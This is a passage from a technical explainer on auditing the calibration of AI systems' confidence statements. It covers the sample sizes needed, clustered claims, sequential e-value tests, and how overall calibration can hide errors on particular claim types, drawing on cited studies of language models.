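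(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 20 true claims out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. The intervals for the four confidence levels in the table of 1,000 claims above are also Wilson intervals.

An auditor who wants to detect a particular fault needs a different calculation. Let *c* be the stated confidence and θ the lower accuracy that the audit should be able to detect. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm about a calibrated system and wants an 80% chance of catching the faulty one (its power), the number is

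*n* = [(1.645√(*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.842√(θ(1 − θ))) / (*c* − θ)]².

An audit needs about 150 claims to detect that claims stated at 95% are true only 90% of the time, and about 250 to detect that claims stated at 90% are true only 85% of the time. It would need about 670 to detect the overconfidence of the system that is right 87% of the time when it states 90%.

These figures come from an approximation that allows fractional numbers of false claims, so the exact requirement is often a little higher. To distinguish 95% accuracy from 90%, the auditor could check 170 claims and flag the system if 14 or more are false. This test would flag a calibrated system 4.7% of the time and the overconfident one 81% of the time.

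### Several levels and claim types

An audit that needs a margin of error of 5 points at every confidence level must label 369 claims at 60%, 246 at 80% and 139 at 90%, or 754 in all. Reporting on five claim types separately raises the total to 3,770, which is about 630 hours of expert time at ten minutes per label. Measuring only the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would take about 250 labels.

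Testing 15 combinations of level and type also makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly calibrated system has a 54% chance of failing at least one. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can correct for this, but the audit then needs even more claims, an increase covered in a later section.

The total of 754 does not include claims at 99%. For those, the formula gives a sample of only 16 claims, because their outcomes vary so little. But a margin of 5 points around 99% extends down to 94%, where the system would be wrong six times as often as it states.

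### Near-certain claims

For claims at 99% or above, an auditor needs to know how many errors there are relative to the few that the system admits to. If a share *r* of the claims is false, the chance of finding no error in *n* independent checks is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When this falls below 5%, a clean record rules out an error rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence. For 1%, that takes 299 claims, and for 0.1% it takes 2,995. If the plan allows for one false claim, the numbers rise by more than half:

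| Error rate to rule out | Claims needed if none is false | Claims needed if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Engineers use the same calculation to test expensive products, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of *n* patients had a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works within subgroups, but with much looser limits. If 300 near-certain claims contain no error but only 30 of them are about drug doses, the upper 95% limit on the error rate for drug doses is still about 10%.

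This is the hardest part of an audit, partly because of the number of labels it takes and partly because a good system will usually fail the test. A system that is perfectly calibrated at 99% gets 1% of those claims wrong, so it has only a 5% chance of making 299 of them without an error. To pass four times out of five, it would need an error rate below about 1 in 1,300. A fairer test would be whether the error rate is below twice the stated rate. For claims at 99%, this means ruling out an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 1%, which takes about 1,000 claims for 80% power. At 99.9%, it takes about 10,000.

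A third difficulty is that the labels have to be more reliable than the claims. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of true claims as false, they will report about three errors in 299 claims that are all true. Few claims will be marked false, so the auditor can recheck all of those, along with a sample of the rest.

Large calibration errors at this level are much easier to find. In the table of 1,000 claims, 8% of those stated at 99% were false. An auditor could have checked 35 of the claims stated at 99% and flagged the system if two or more were false. This test would flag a calibrated system less than 5% of the time and a system with an 8% error rate 78% of the time.

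When a run that was meant to be free of errors produces one, the developers may fix its cause and ask for a fresh start. Restarting gives a weak system repeated chances to pass. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run of 299 claims in ten attempts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on safety-critical software. They found that, when working out how many more tests to run, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

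Even a long run without failures can be weak evidence of reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor needs further evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations for an absence of failures. In an audit, one such explanation is that nearly all the claims were about the same thing.

### Claims from the same document

All the numbers so far assume independent claims. But claims in one document often depend on the same source or the same misunderstanding, so once one is false, the others are more likely to be false too. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with a figure called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends for model evaluations. If each document supplies *m* claims and the correlation between the labels of two claims from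 the same document is ρ, the design effect is

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

and *n* claims have an effective sample size of *n*/*D*. With 20 claims per document and a correlation of 0.1, *D* is 2.9, so 1,000 claims are worth about 345 independent ones. The 246 claims needed for a margin of 5 points become 714.

Checking more claims in the same documents helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.1, a document is worth at most 1/0.1 = 10 independent claims, however long it is, so 50 documents are worth at most 500. If the auditor instead takes two claims from each of 500 documents, the 1,000 claims are worth about 909 independent ones. It is usually better to check a few claims in each of many documents, unless reading a new document takes much longer than checking another claim in an old one.

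The correlation is rarely known in advance, but the auditor can measure its effect once the labels are in. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a model's average score when questions come in groups. For the calibration gap, let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the stated confidence of claim *i* minus its label, and let *d̄* be the average of these differences. Then

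SE = (1/*n*) √(Σ<sub>documents</sub> (Σ<sub>*i* in document</sub> (*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*))²).

A document's inner sum is large when its errors all go in the same direction, and smaller when they are unrelated, because unrelated errors partly cancel. Using *d* instead of the label also rewards a system for lowering its confidence on documents that are hard for it, since its errors there are less surprising.

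Miller compared this standard error with the ordinary one on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (250 problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

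The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information about a model's average score. The MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. These correlations are between scores, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the gaps in another set of claims are equally correlated.

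For the ECE and other measures without a simple formula, an auditor can resample whole documents, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 50 documents at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the claims in each document together, recomputes the measure, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval, though for the ECE this interval is also affected by the measure's upward bias. Resampling single claims would break up the documents and make the interval too narrow.

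Neither method works well with few documents. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate raise false alarms 8–12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the grouped standard error gave unreliable intervals in small samples. Both methods fail completely when every near-certain claim checked is true, because data without errors can't show whether errors cluster. The auditor then has to assume a value for the correlation. With a design effect of 2.9, the audit needs roughly 870 claims instead of 299.

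### Testing the whole calibration curve

When a system states its confidence in a few round numbers, the auditor can test each level separately with the methods above. Confidences that can take any value, such as token probabilities, are harder to test. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no test can reliably detect miscalibration of a given size in such confidences without assuming something about the calibration curve, which is the actual share of claims that are true at each stated confidence.

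The curve might weave above and below the diagonal many times within a narrow range of confidence. If the waves are so narrow that two checked claims seldom fall in the same one, the labels look like those of a calibrated system. Checking more claims would reveal these waves, but a curve with even narrower ones would still go undetected. Requiring the curve to be continuous doesn't rule this out, because a continuous curve can have arbitrarily narrow waves.

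T-Cal therefore assumes a degree of smoothness, *s*. At *s* = 1, the gap can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in stated confidence. The test sorts claims into bins, adds up the squared gaps, subtracts what chance would contribute, and compares the result with a threshold. For *n* true-or-false claims, the smallest calibration error it can reliably detect is proportional to *n*<sup>−2*s*/(4*s*+1)</sup>, and no test can improve on that rate. At *s* = 1 this is *n*<sup>−2/5</sup>, so the number of claims needed to detect an error of ε grows as 1/ε<sup>2.5</sup>. The best number of bins grows with the sample, to about 40 for 10,000 claims. Since auditors seldom know *s*, a second version runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and applies a stricter threshold to each, which makes it slightly less sensitive.

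Lee and colleagues applied their tests to image classifiers on 10,000 pictures, after adjusting the classifiers' confidence with several standard corrections. One corrected classifier failed with an ECE of 0.62%, while another passed with 1.13%. A lower ECE doesn't guarantee a better test result, because the size of an error is different from the strength of the evidence for it.

Hu and colleagues study an easier problem, which is to test the distance to calibration instead of the ECE. Their test must pass a perfectly calibrated system and fail one whose distance is at least ε, each with probability at least two thirds. The number of claims needed grows only as 1/ε², and no test can achieve slower growth. For binned versions of the ECE, they prove that the number needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε<sup>2.5</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors.

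Testing the distance from calibration takes fewer claims because narrow waves, which are hard to detect, barely affect it. If a system is always wrong at 49% and always right at 51%, its ECE is 0.49 but its distance from calibration is only 0.01, so a test based on distance doesn't have to detect the error. Detecting an error of 1 point instead of 5 takes 25 times as many claims for the distance and about 56 times as many for the binned ECE. Ignoring narrow waves is reasonable if users would treat 49% and 51% alike, but software that acts only above 50% would treat them very differently.

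These theorems describe how the required number of claims grows but don't specify the constants, so an auditor can't use them to calculate a sample size. The most developed guidance on choosing a sample size comes from medicine.

### Guidance from clinical risk models

A clinical risk model estimates each patient's probability of an event, such as death in hospital, and researchers check its calibration on new patients before doctors rely on it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on smaller samples drawn from a large set of patient records. They concluded that a study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Studies count events because rarer outcomes require larger samples, as *External validation of clinical prediction models* notes. For an AI system that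 is usually right, the rare events are its false claims. If 5% of its claims are false, an auditor needs to check about 2,000 claims to find 100 false ones.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predicted probabilities are spread. They instead calculate the number of patients needed for each of several measures and take the largest. The calibration slope often requires the most patients. To find it, researchers convert the predicted probabilities *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit a straight line relating them to the log-odds of the event. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

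Their worked example is a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% did. A 95% interval of width 0.3 for the slope takes 949 patients, while comparing the total number of predicted and observed events takes 423. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 takes 2,137 patients. To judge whether that is worthwhile, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model at each size and drew all the calibration curves on one plot:

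| Patients | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|
| 233 (100 events) | 20–25 points |
| 466 (200 events) | 15–20 points |
| 949 | 5–15 points |
| 2,137 | 5–10 points |

Calibration curves based on 100 patients were almost useless. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. Researchers judged 949 patients a sensible target, since more than doubling that number would narrow the spread only a little.

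Auditors of AI systems can copy this simulation. They need only a rough estimate, from a small pilot sample, of how often the system states each confidence level. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) also gives formulas for the power to detect a slope that differs from its target. Estimating the slope takes fewer claims than estimating a separate gap at every level, because one line is fitted to all the claims. However, the slope can miss a fault confined to one level, such as too many errors at 99%.

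Riley and colleagues also advise recruiting extra patients to allow for missing data. An auditor who expects 12% of claims to remain unresolved needs to check about 280 claims to get 246 usable labels. The extra checks restore precision, but they don't remove the bias that arises if the unresolved claims differ from the rest.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose an auditor checks 50 claims stated at 90% and finds 43 true. A calibrated system would get 43 or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so the test finds no significant miscalibration. But the auditor would be wrong to report that the system is calibrated, because the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 93%, which allows for overconfidence of up to 16 points. If the system's true accuracy were 85%, a test of 50 claims at the 5% significance level would detect the miscalibration only about one time in five.

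Lee and colleagues likewise note that when T-Cal fails to reject calibration, this means only that there is no significant evidence against it. A careless or underfunded audit is therefore the easiest kind to pass. Very large audits have the opposite problem. No real system is perfectly calibrated, so with enough claims a test will detect even a harmless gap.

An auditor can avoid both problems by choosing a tolerance in advance and testing whether the error exceeds it. If overconfidence of up to 5 points is acceptable for claims stated with 90% confidence, the auditor assumes that the accuracy is 85% or lower and tests whether the labels rule this out. If the true accuracy is 90%, about 280 claims give an 80% chance of ruling it out. That is close to the 250 needed to detect an accuracy of 85%, but a small sample now makes the system less likely to pass instead of more likely.

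*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to the whole calibration curve. The method assumes that claims made with higher confidence are at least as likely to be true. A lower limit on accuracy for claims between 70% and 80% then also holds for every claim above 80%, and an upper limit for those same claims also holds for every claim below 70%. Combining these limits across the whole scale gives a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% confidence. If the band stays within 5 points of the diagonal, the auditor can say that no confidence level is off by more than that.

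A usefully narrow band requires a sample of at least 5,000 claims, although the band is narrower where nearly all or nearly none of the claims are true. In one example, the most common clinical test of calibration clearly rejected a model that predicts low birth weight. But the band contained the diagonal everywhere and showed that the model was very accurate for risks below 10%, which mattered most.

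Auditors can state their result in the same form without any special method. In the table of 1,000 claims, the interval for the gap at 90% ran from −0.3 to +7.3 points, so the auditors could write, "We found no clear miscalibration at 90%, and we can rule out overconfidence of more than about 7 points." Readers can then decide whether 7 points would matter to them.

### Checking results as they arrive

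Many audits have no fixed end, because the system keeps making claims and labels keep coming in. Someone who runs an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about a calibrated system roughly 19% of the time. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is practically certain. Testing only once, after all the planned data is in, avoids this but can leave users exposed to a fault that was obvious months earlier.

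*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this problem with e-values, which behave like the winnings of someone who bets against the forecaster. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) gives the version for events that either happen or don't. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Before learning whether a claim with stated confidence *c* is true, the auditor chooses a rival probability *q*. The auditor then multiplies the stake by *q*/*c* if the claim is true, or by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *c*) if it is false. These factors are the likelihood ratios from the bridge example.

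For a calibrated system, the average multiplier is *c* × *q*/*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *c*) = 1, so no choice of *q* increases the stake on average. The chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. The auditor can stop and reject calibration as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the auditor bets on 85% whenever the system states 90%. Each true claim multiplies the stake by 0.944 and each false one by 1.5. If the system is right 85% of the time, the stake takes about 250 claims on average to reach 20, which is close to the number the fixed test needs. If it is right only 80% of the time, the stake takes about 85. The auditor can estimate a good *q* from the labels seen so far, as Henzi and colleagues do. But *q* must never depend on the label of the claim being bet on, and the claims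 must stay in their natural order, because someone who tries many orders can find one that happens to make the stake grow.

E-values also avoid the arbitrary choice of bins. Henzi and colleagues changed the bins in the classical test and got *p*-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same set of predictions about credit card defaults in Taiwan, so a researcher could have obtained almost any result by choosing the bins. But tests based on e-values have less power than the classical test when the sample size is fixed in advance.

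Watching the stake over time can reveal faults that the final total hides. Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations. Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of possible values, and the test checked whether the observed values fell in each part of that range as often as forecast. The wind speed forecasts for Schwerin looked well calibrated over the full period of about five years, and the final e-value was close to zero. But the e-value had been above 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other direction afterwards, and the two errors cancelled. It is valid to reject calibration because of the earlier peak, since a calibrated forecaster would have had less than a one in 10 million chance of ever producing it.

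Multiplying the stake after each of 20 related claims from the same document would count one misunderstanding 20 times and could lead the auditor to reject a system that is calibrated overall. The auditor can instead average the multipliers within each document and multiply the stake by that average once per document, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value.

Overlapping forecasts cause a similar difficulty. If a system makes a 30-day forecast every day, the auditor must place 29 more bets before learning the result of the first. Arnold and colleagues split such a series into 30 interleaved ones, each containing every thirtieth forecast, and average their stakes. The threshold must then rise by a factor of 2.718 × ln *k* for forecasts *k* steps ahead, according to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023). For 30-day forecasts, the stake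 must reach about 185 instead of 20.

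## How good overall calibration can hide errors on one kind of claim

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and states each with 90% confidence. Of these, 800 are simple facts, such as dates and capital cities, and 95% of them are true. The other 200 are statistical claims, such as rates and percentages, and only 70% of them are true.

| Claim type | Claims | True | Share true | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
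| Simple facts | 800 | 760 | 95% | −5 points |
| Statistical claims | 200 | 140 | 70% | +20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 points |

Exactly 900 of the claims are true, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. Yet 30% of its statistical claims are false, three times as many as its confidence implies. The ECE, SmoothECE and distance to calibration are all zero because they depend only on the stated confidences and the labels. Checking a million claims in the same proportions would still give an overall gap of zero.

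### Opposite errors and small groups

The overall gap is the average of each type's gap, weighted by that type's share of the claims: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0, so the two errors cancel. The Canadian intelligence analysts' errors also canceled overall, but they occurred at different probability levels, so they were visible in a table by level. Here both types share one confidence level, so a table by level cannot separate them.

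If only a few of the claims are of the badly calibrated type, a slight opposite error in the rest is enough to cancel it in the overall average. For example, if 2% of the claims are overconfident by 30 points, the average error is zero when the other 98% are underconfident by about 0.6 points. An auditor who looked only at the 98% would call them well calibrated.

Many well-calibrated claims can also hide errors in a small group, even when no opposite errors cancel them out. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 claims, each made with 90% confidence. Of these, 980 are perfectly calibrated, but the other 20, all about drug doses, are true only 60% of the time. The overall gap is then 0.6 points. Chance alone typically moves the overall gap of a calibrated system by about 1 point in a sample of this size, so the audit would probably miss the problem. A much larger audit would detect the gap, but a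 reader would reasonably dismiss 0.6 points as harmless.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports small overall calibration gaps that hid larger ones in software that predicts, early in a task, whether an AI agent will succeed or fail. Across all settings, the gap was 1.7 points for predictions of success and 4.2 points for predictions of failure. When the researchers split the results by the setting in which they had used the predictor, three of the gaps were 14.2, 11.1 and 10.5 points. Correcting for how common failure was had reduced the overall gap for failure from 10.6 points to 4.2, but it left the largest errors in single settings almost unchanged.

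An audit's result can depend on its mix of claims. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the open model Qwen3 30B had an ECE of 2.6 points on school mathematics problems and 18.1 points on trivia questions. In a test with nine mathematics problems for every trivia question, its pooled ECE would be at most about 4 points, even though its calibration on trivia would be just as poor.

### Grouping loss

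An average can hide an error through cancellation or dilution. The error itself often arises because the stated confidence doesn't reflect something relevant to whether the claim is true. In the example, the system states 90% confidence for both types of claim, but anyone who knows that a claim is statistical can tell that it is riskier than that number suggests.

Grouping loss measures the error that remains in a calibrated model when claims with the same stated confidence differ in how likely they are to be true. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate it for modern neural networks. Let *Q* be the probability that a claim is true given everything that describes it, and let *C* be the share of true claims among all those with the same stated confidence. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average of (*Q* − *C*)², which is the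 variance of *Q* among claims with the same stated confidence, averaged over all claims. It is zero only if claims with the same stated confidence are all equally likely to be true. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a set of people. Everyone in one part of the set might have cancer, while only 20% of another part do.

In the example of 1,000 claims, *C* is 0.9, and the variance of the labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It splits into two parts:

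- within types: 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.2 × (0.70 × 0.30) = 0.08
- between types: 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.90)² = 0.01

The 0.01 is the grouping loss. Its square root, 10 points, is the typical distance between the stated 90% and the share of claims of the same type that are true. The system's Brier score is 0.09 and would fall to 0.08 if the system stated 95% for facts and 70% for statistics. In Murphy's decomposition, the grouping loss is resolution the system could have had but didn't. An auditor can't detect this loss from the Brier score alone, because a system whose every claim had a 90% chance of being true would also score 0.09.

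The grouping loss of 0.01 is a minimum, since finer types might reveal more. Suppose half of the statistical claims come from official publications and are true 90% of the time, while the rest are true 50% of the time. The grouping loss then rises to 0.018, and the variance within types falls to 0.072. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that any division into groups gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because some variation may remain inside the groups.

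Dividing the claims finely enough separates the true ones from the false ones, and then the whole 0.09 counts as grouping loss. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this extreme case to show that calibration on a set of questions does not guarantee calibration on its subsets. They point out that a calibrated model is badly miscalibrated on the questions it gets wrong. This is true of every model that makes mistakes, but nobody can pick out those questions without the answers. A claim type is a fair test only if someone could recognise its members before learning which of them are true. Dawid's theorem about selected days has the same condition.

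### Why a new number cannot fix it

The usual remedy for miscalibration is to remap the confidences, for instance by reading every "90%" as 80%. But a rule that takes only the stated number as input has to treat all 1,000 claims in the example alike. Replacing 90% with 70% would fix the statistical claims and make the facts underconfident by 25 points. Whatever the new number *r* is, the gaps for the two types stay 25 points apart, and the average squared gap is

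0.8 × (*r* − 0.95)² + 0.2 × (*r* − 0.70)² = (*r* − 0.90)² + 0.01,

which never falls below the grouping loss of 0.01. Merging several confidence levels into one can only add to the loss, because more unlike claims then share a number. Removing it takes a second input, such as the claim type.

Remapping can even hide an error that was visible before. Suppose that 85% of the facts and 65% of the statistical claims had been true. At 90% confidence, the system would be overconfident by 5 points on the facts and 25 on the statistical claims, and any reasonable audit would detect the overall gap of 9 points. If its developers then lowered every 90% to 81%, the overall gap would be zero, but the system would be underconfident by 4 points on the facts and still overconfident by 16 on the statistical claims. The statistical claims would be better calibrated than before, but the overall result would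 no longer show any error.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 15 image classifiers on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renderings of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration left it unchanged. After recalibration, one classifier, ConvNeXt, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some of the images and underconfident on others. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those they had learned from. Similarly, a language model that matched questions to topics had grouping loss on five topics absent from its training and showed no sign of it on the five it had trained on. A system may therefore need the closest inspection on material unlike its training data, though these experiments involved classifiers with fixed sets of answers.

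### Birth dates and biographies

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same problem in chatbots' factual answers. They asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, when each of about 5,000 people was born, and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Overall, the reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. When they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

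Chen and colleagues measured a grouping loss of only about 0.002 for these answers, which corresponds to a typical spread of less than 5 points. Grouping loss is itself an average, so it can also hide severe errors on a few nationalities. A group that makes up 2% of the questions and is off by 30 points adds only about 0.002. Across all 12 combinations of model, confidence measure and kind of question, ordinary miscalibration was at least four times the measured grouping loss. The grouping loss estimates are lower bounds, but plain overconfidence was probably the bigger problem for these models.

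Liu and Wu's larger study, *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), used long answers and many more groups. They had two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, write biographies of 8,541 people drawn from a collection of real Google searches and related Wikipedia articles. Software split the biographies into 206,620 claims by Llama and 297,714 by Mistral, then labelled each claim by checking it against Wikipedia. One measure of confidence in a claim was the share of four further biographies of the same person that supported it.

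Liu and Wu described each person by nationality, sex or gender, whether they played professional sport, whether they had an entry in a film database, and how many properties Wikidata, a public database, listed for them. Single attributes and pairs of attributes gave 77 overlapping groups. The researchers fitted a standard correction to the confidences for 80% of the people, measured calibration on the other 20%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. For Llama, the typical errors (root mean square over confidence levels) were:

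| Confidence used | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57 points | 65 points |
| After the standard correction | 1.5 points | 24 points |
| After a correction that also used the group attributes | 1.2 points | 8 points |

Liu and Wu report squared errors of 0.00022 overall and 0.05791 in the worst group after the standard correction, a ratio of about 263. In percentage points, which are easier to relate to a stated confidence, the worst group's error was about 16 times the overall error. The standard correction helped that group, but far less than the overall figure suggests. The worst group's error was still 24 to 27 points for both models and all three confidence measures, one of which was the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 5.

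The worst group in the table was people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. Squared errors don't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but overconfidence about little-known people seems the most likely explanation. Using the group attributes removed most of the error, so the raw confidence had evidently left out useful information. It also lowered Llama's Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143, a drop close to the 0.01 difference in the example of facts and statistics.

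The worst of 77 groups will tend to look worse than it is, because picking the worst favours groups with bad luck. Chance affects small groups most, so Liu and Wu left out any with less than 5% of the test data. The smallest remaining groups had roughly 2,000 of Llama's claims. With five confidence levels, chance would produce a typical error of at most 2.5 points in a group of that size, or about 4.5 points if claims about the same person had a correlation of 0.1. Both are far below the 24-point error in the worst group. Because of the cutoff, however, the study can't show how bad calibration was for rarer groups.

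Labelling errors are a more serious worry. Llama 2 7B, a weak model by current standards, labelled which claims Wikipedia supported. Articles about obscure people tend to be short, and if the labeller marked claims as false because the article didn't mention them, it would have exaggerated the error for the groups that came out worst. The same groups gained most from the extra information in both models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Bad labels are still a possible one, because the same labeller labelled both models' claims.

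### Regions that nobody had named

Liu and Wu had to decide in advance which attributes might matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead trained software to find the questions on which a model was over- or underconfident, using the model's internal representation of each question. They applied it to all 48 pairings of 12 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and four datasets: two of general exam questions, one of medical exam questions, and one of paired chatbot answers that people had compared. For each pairing, they trained the software on 80% of the items and measured calibration on a separate 10%.

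They compared the SmoothECE of the whole test set with that of the worse of two regions, one where the model was predicted to be overconfident and one where it was predicted to be underconfident. In 18 of the 48 pairings, the region's error was at least 6 points higher. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Its calibration error was about 13 points higher in the worse region, which held over a third of the test items, than overall. The dataset comes divided into questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, but looking at these two parts separately did not reveal the problem.

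Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst regions in those 18 pairings held 41% of the test items on average, but their figures for the individual pairings average about 26% and range from under 1% to 48%. By either count, many of the regions are too large for dilution to hide their errors, so cancellation must account for much of the effect. As expected, remapping the confidences improved calibration overall but often made it worse on items where it had been good.

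Some of the 18 gaps are weak evidence. For the smallest Gemma 3 model on one set of exam questions, the gap was 11 points, but the region held about eight questions, or 0.7% of the test items. To see what gaps their method would find by chance, the researchers shuffled the training labels in six pairings and repeated the whole search 20 times for each. In three pairings the average gap fell to zero, but for Qwen3-8B on the chatbot answers it was still 6.3 points, above the 6-point threshold. One likely reason is that shuffled labels make confident answers look overconfident, so the software sorts items by confidence, which an ordinary reliability diagram already does. The real gap in that pairing was 13.5 points, so this effect leaves about half of it unexplained. In all six pairings, the real gap was clearly larger than the gap with shuffled labels.

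In 13 of the 48 pairings, the worst region was at most half a point worse than the whole. Some of those models were still overconfident almost everywhere, but the overall figure already showed this error because the regions shared it. Seven of the 18 large gaps came from the chatbot answers, where the label was a person's preference and not a fact.

The biggest limit is that all 12 were base models, not yet trained as assistants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their confidences cover a wider range and tend to be better calibrated. The confidences were also token probabilities for an answer letter, whereas an assistant's users see words or a stated percentage.

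### Models trained as assistants

The evidence on post-trained models, the ones people use, is thinner and more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. The four types of question were spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known texts, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

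Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. These opposite errors hid very little, since its overall ECE was still 34 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall ECE of 7 points and was underconfident on all four types, so errors on one type didn't cancel errors on another. Neither model shows good overall calibration hiding poor calibration on one type. But a test of this size could easily miss a 10-point error on one type, because with 50 questions per type the 95% margin of error can reach 14 points. The researchers asked each question three times, but this adds little information.

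Other results also suggest that assistants tend to err in one direction. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that models were overconfident on all three datasets, though by considerably different amounts. An overall gap would reveal this overconfidence but understate it for the worst dataset. If the developers then corrected the overall gap with a single remapping, as in the example where 90% became 81%, the differences between datasets would remain but the overall gap would no longer reveal a problem.

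Post-trained models may be especially prone to grouping loss because they use so few distinct confidence scores. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models answering science questions mostly gave a handful of high scores, which had no correlation with accuracy. When a model gives 95% to nearly every claim, its stated confidence doesn't distinguish easy claims from hard ones.

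Language is the clearest example so far of post-training making a model badly calibrated on one group of claims. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more confident in languages with little training data, but not more accurate, even when the tuning data contained none of those languages. Whether an overall figure would reveal this overconfidence depends on the model and its users. According to *Beyond the Final Layer*, Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language, including English, so an audit in any of them would have found the problem. Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English. Its ECE in Chinese was 42 points, but if 2% of the claims in an audit were in Chinese, they would add less than 1 point to the overall ECE.

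## Choosing claim types and testing each one

To find errors confined to one kind of claim, the auditor has to sort the claims into types, and should choose those types before seeing any labels.

### Types that can be recognised in advance

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses a rain forecaster to show why types need to be recognisable. A year ahead, the forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecaster was far more pessimistic about A's sunny days than about B's, but "sunny days in A" isn't a fair group to test, because nobody could have picked them out in advance.

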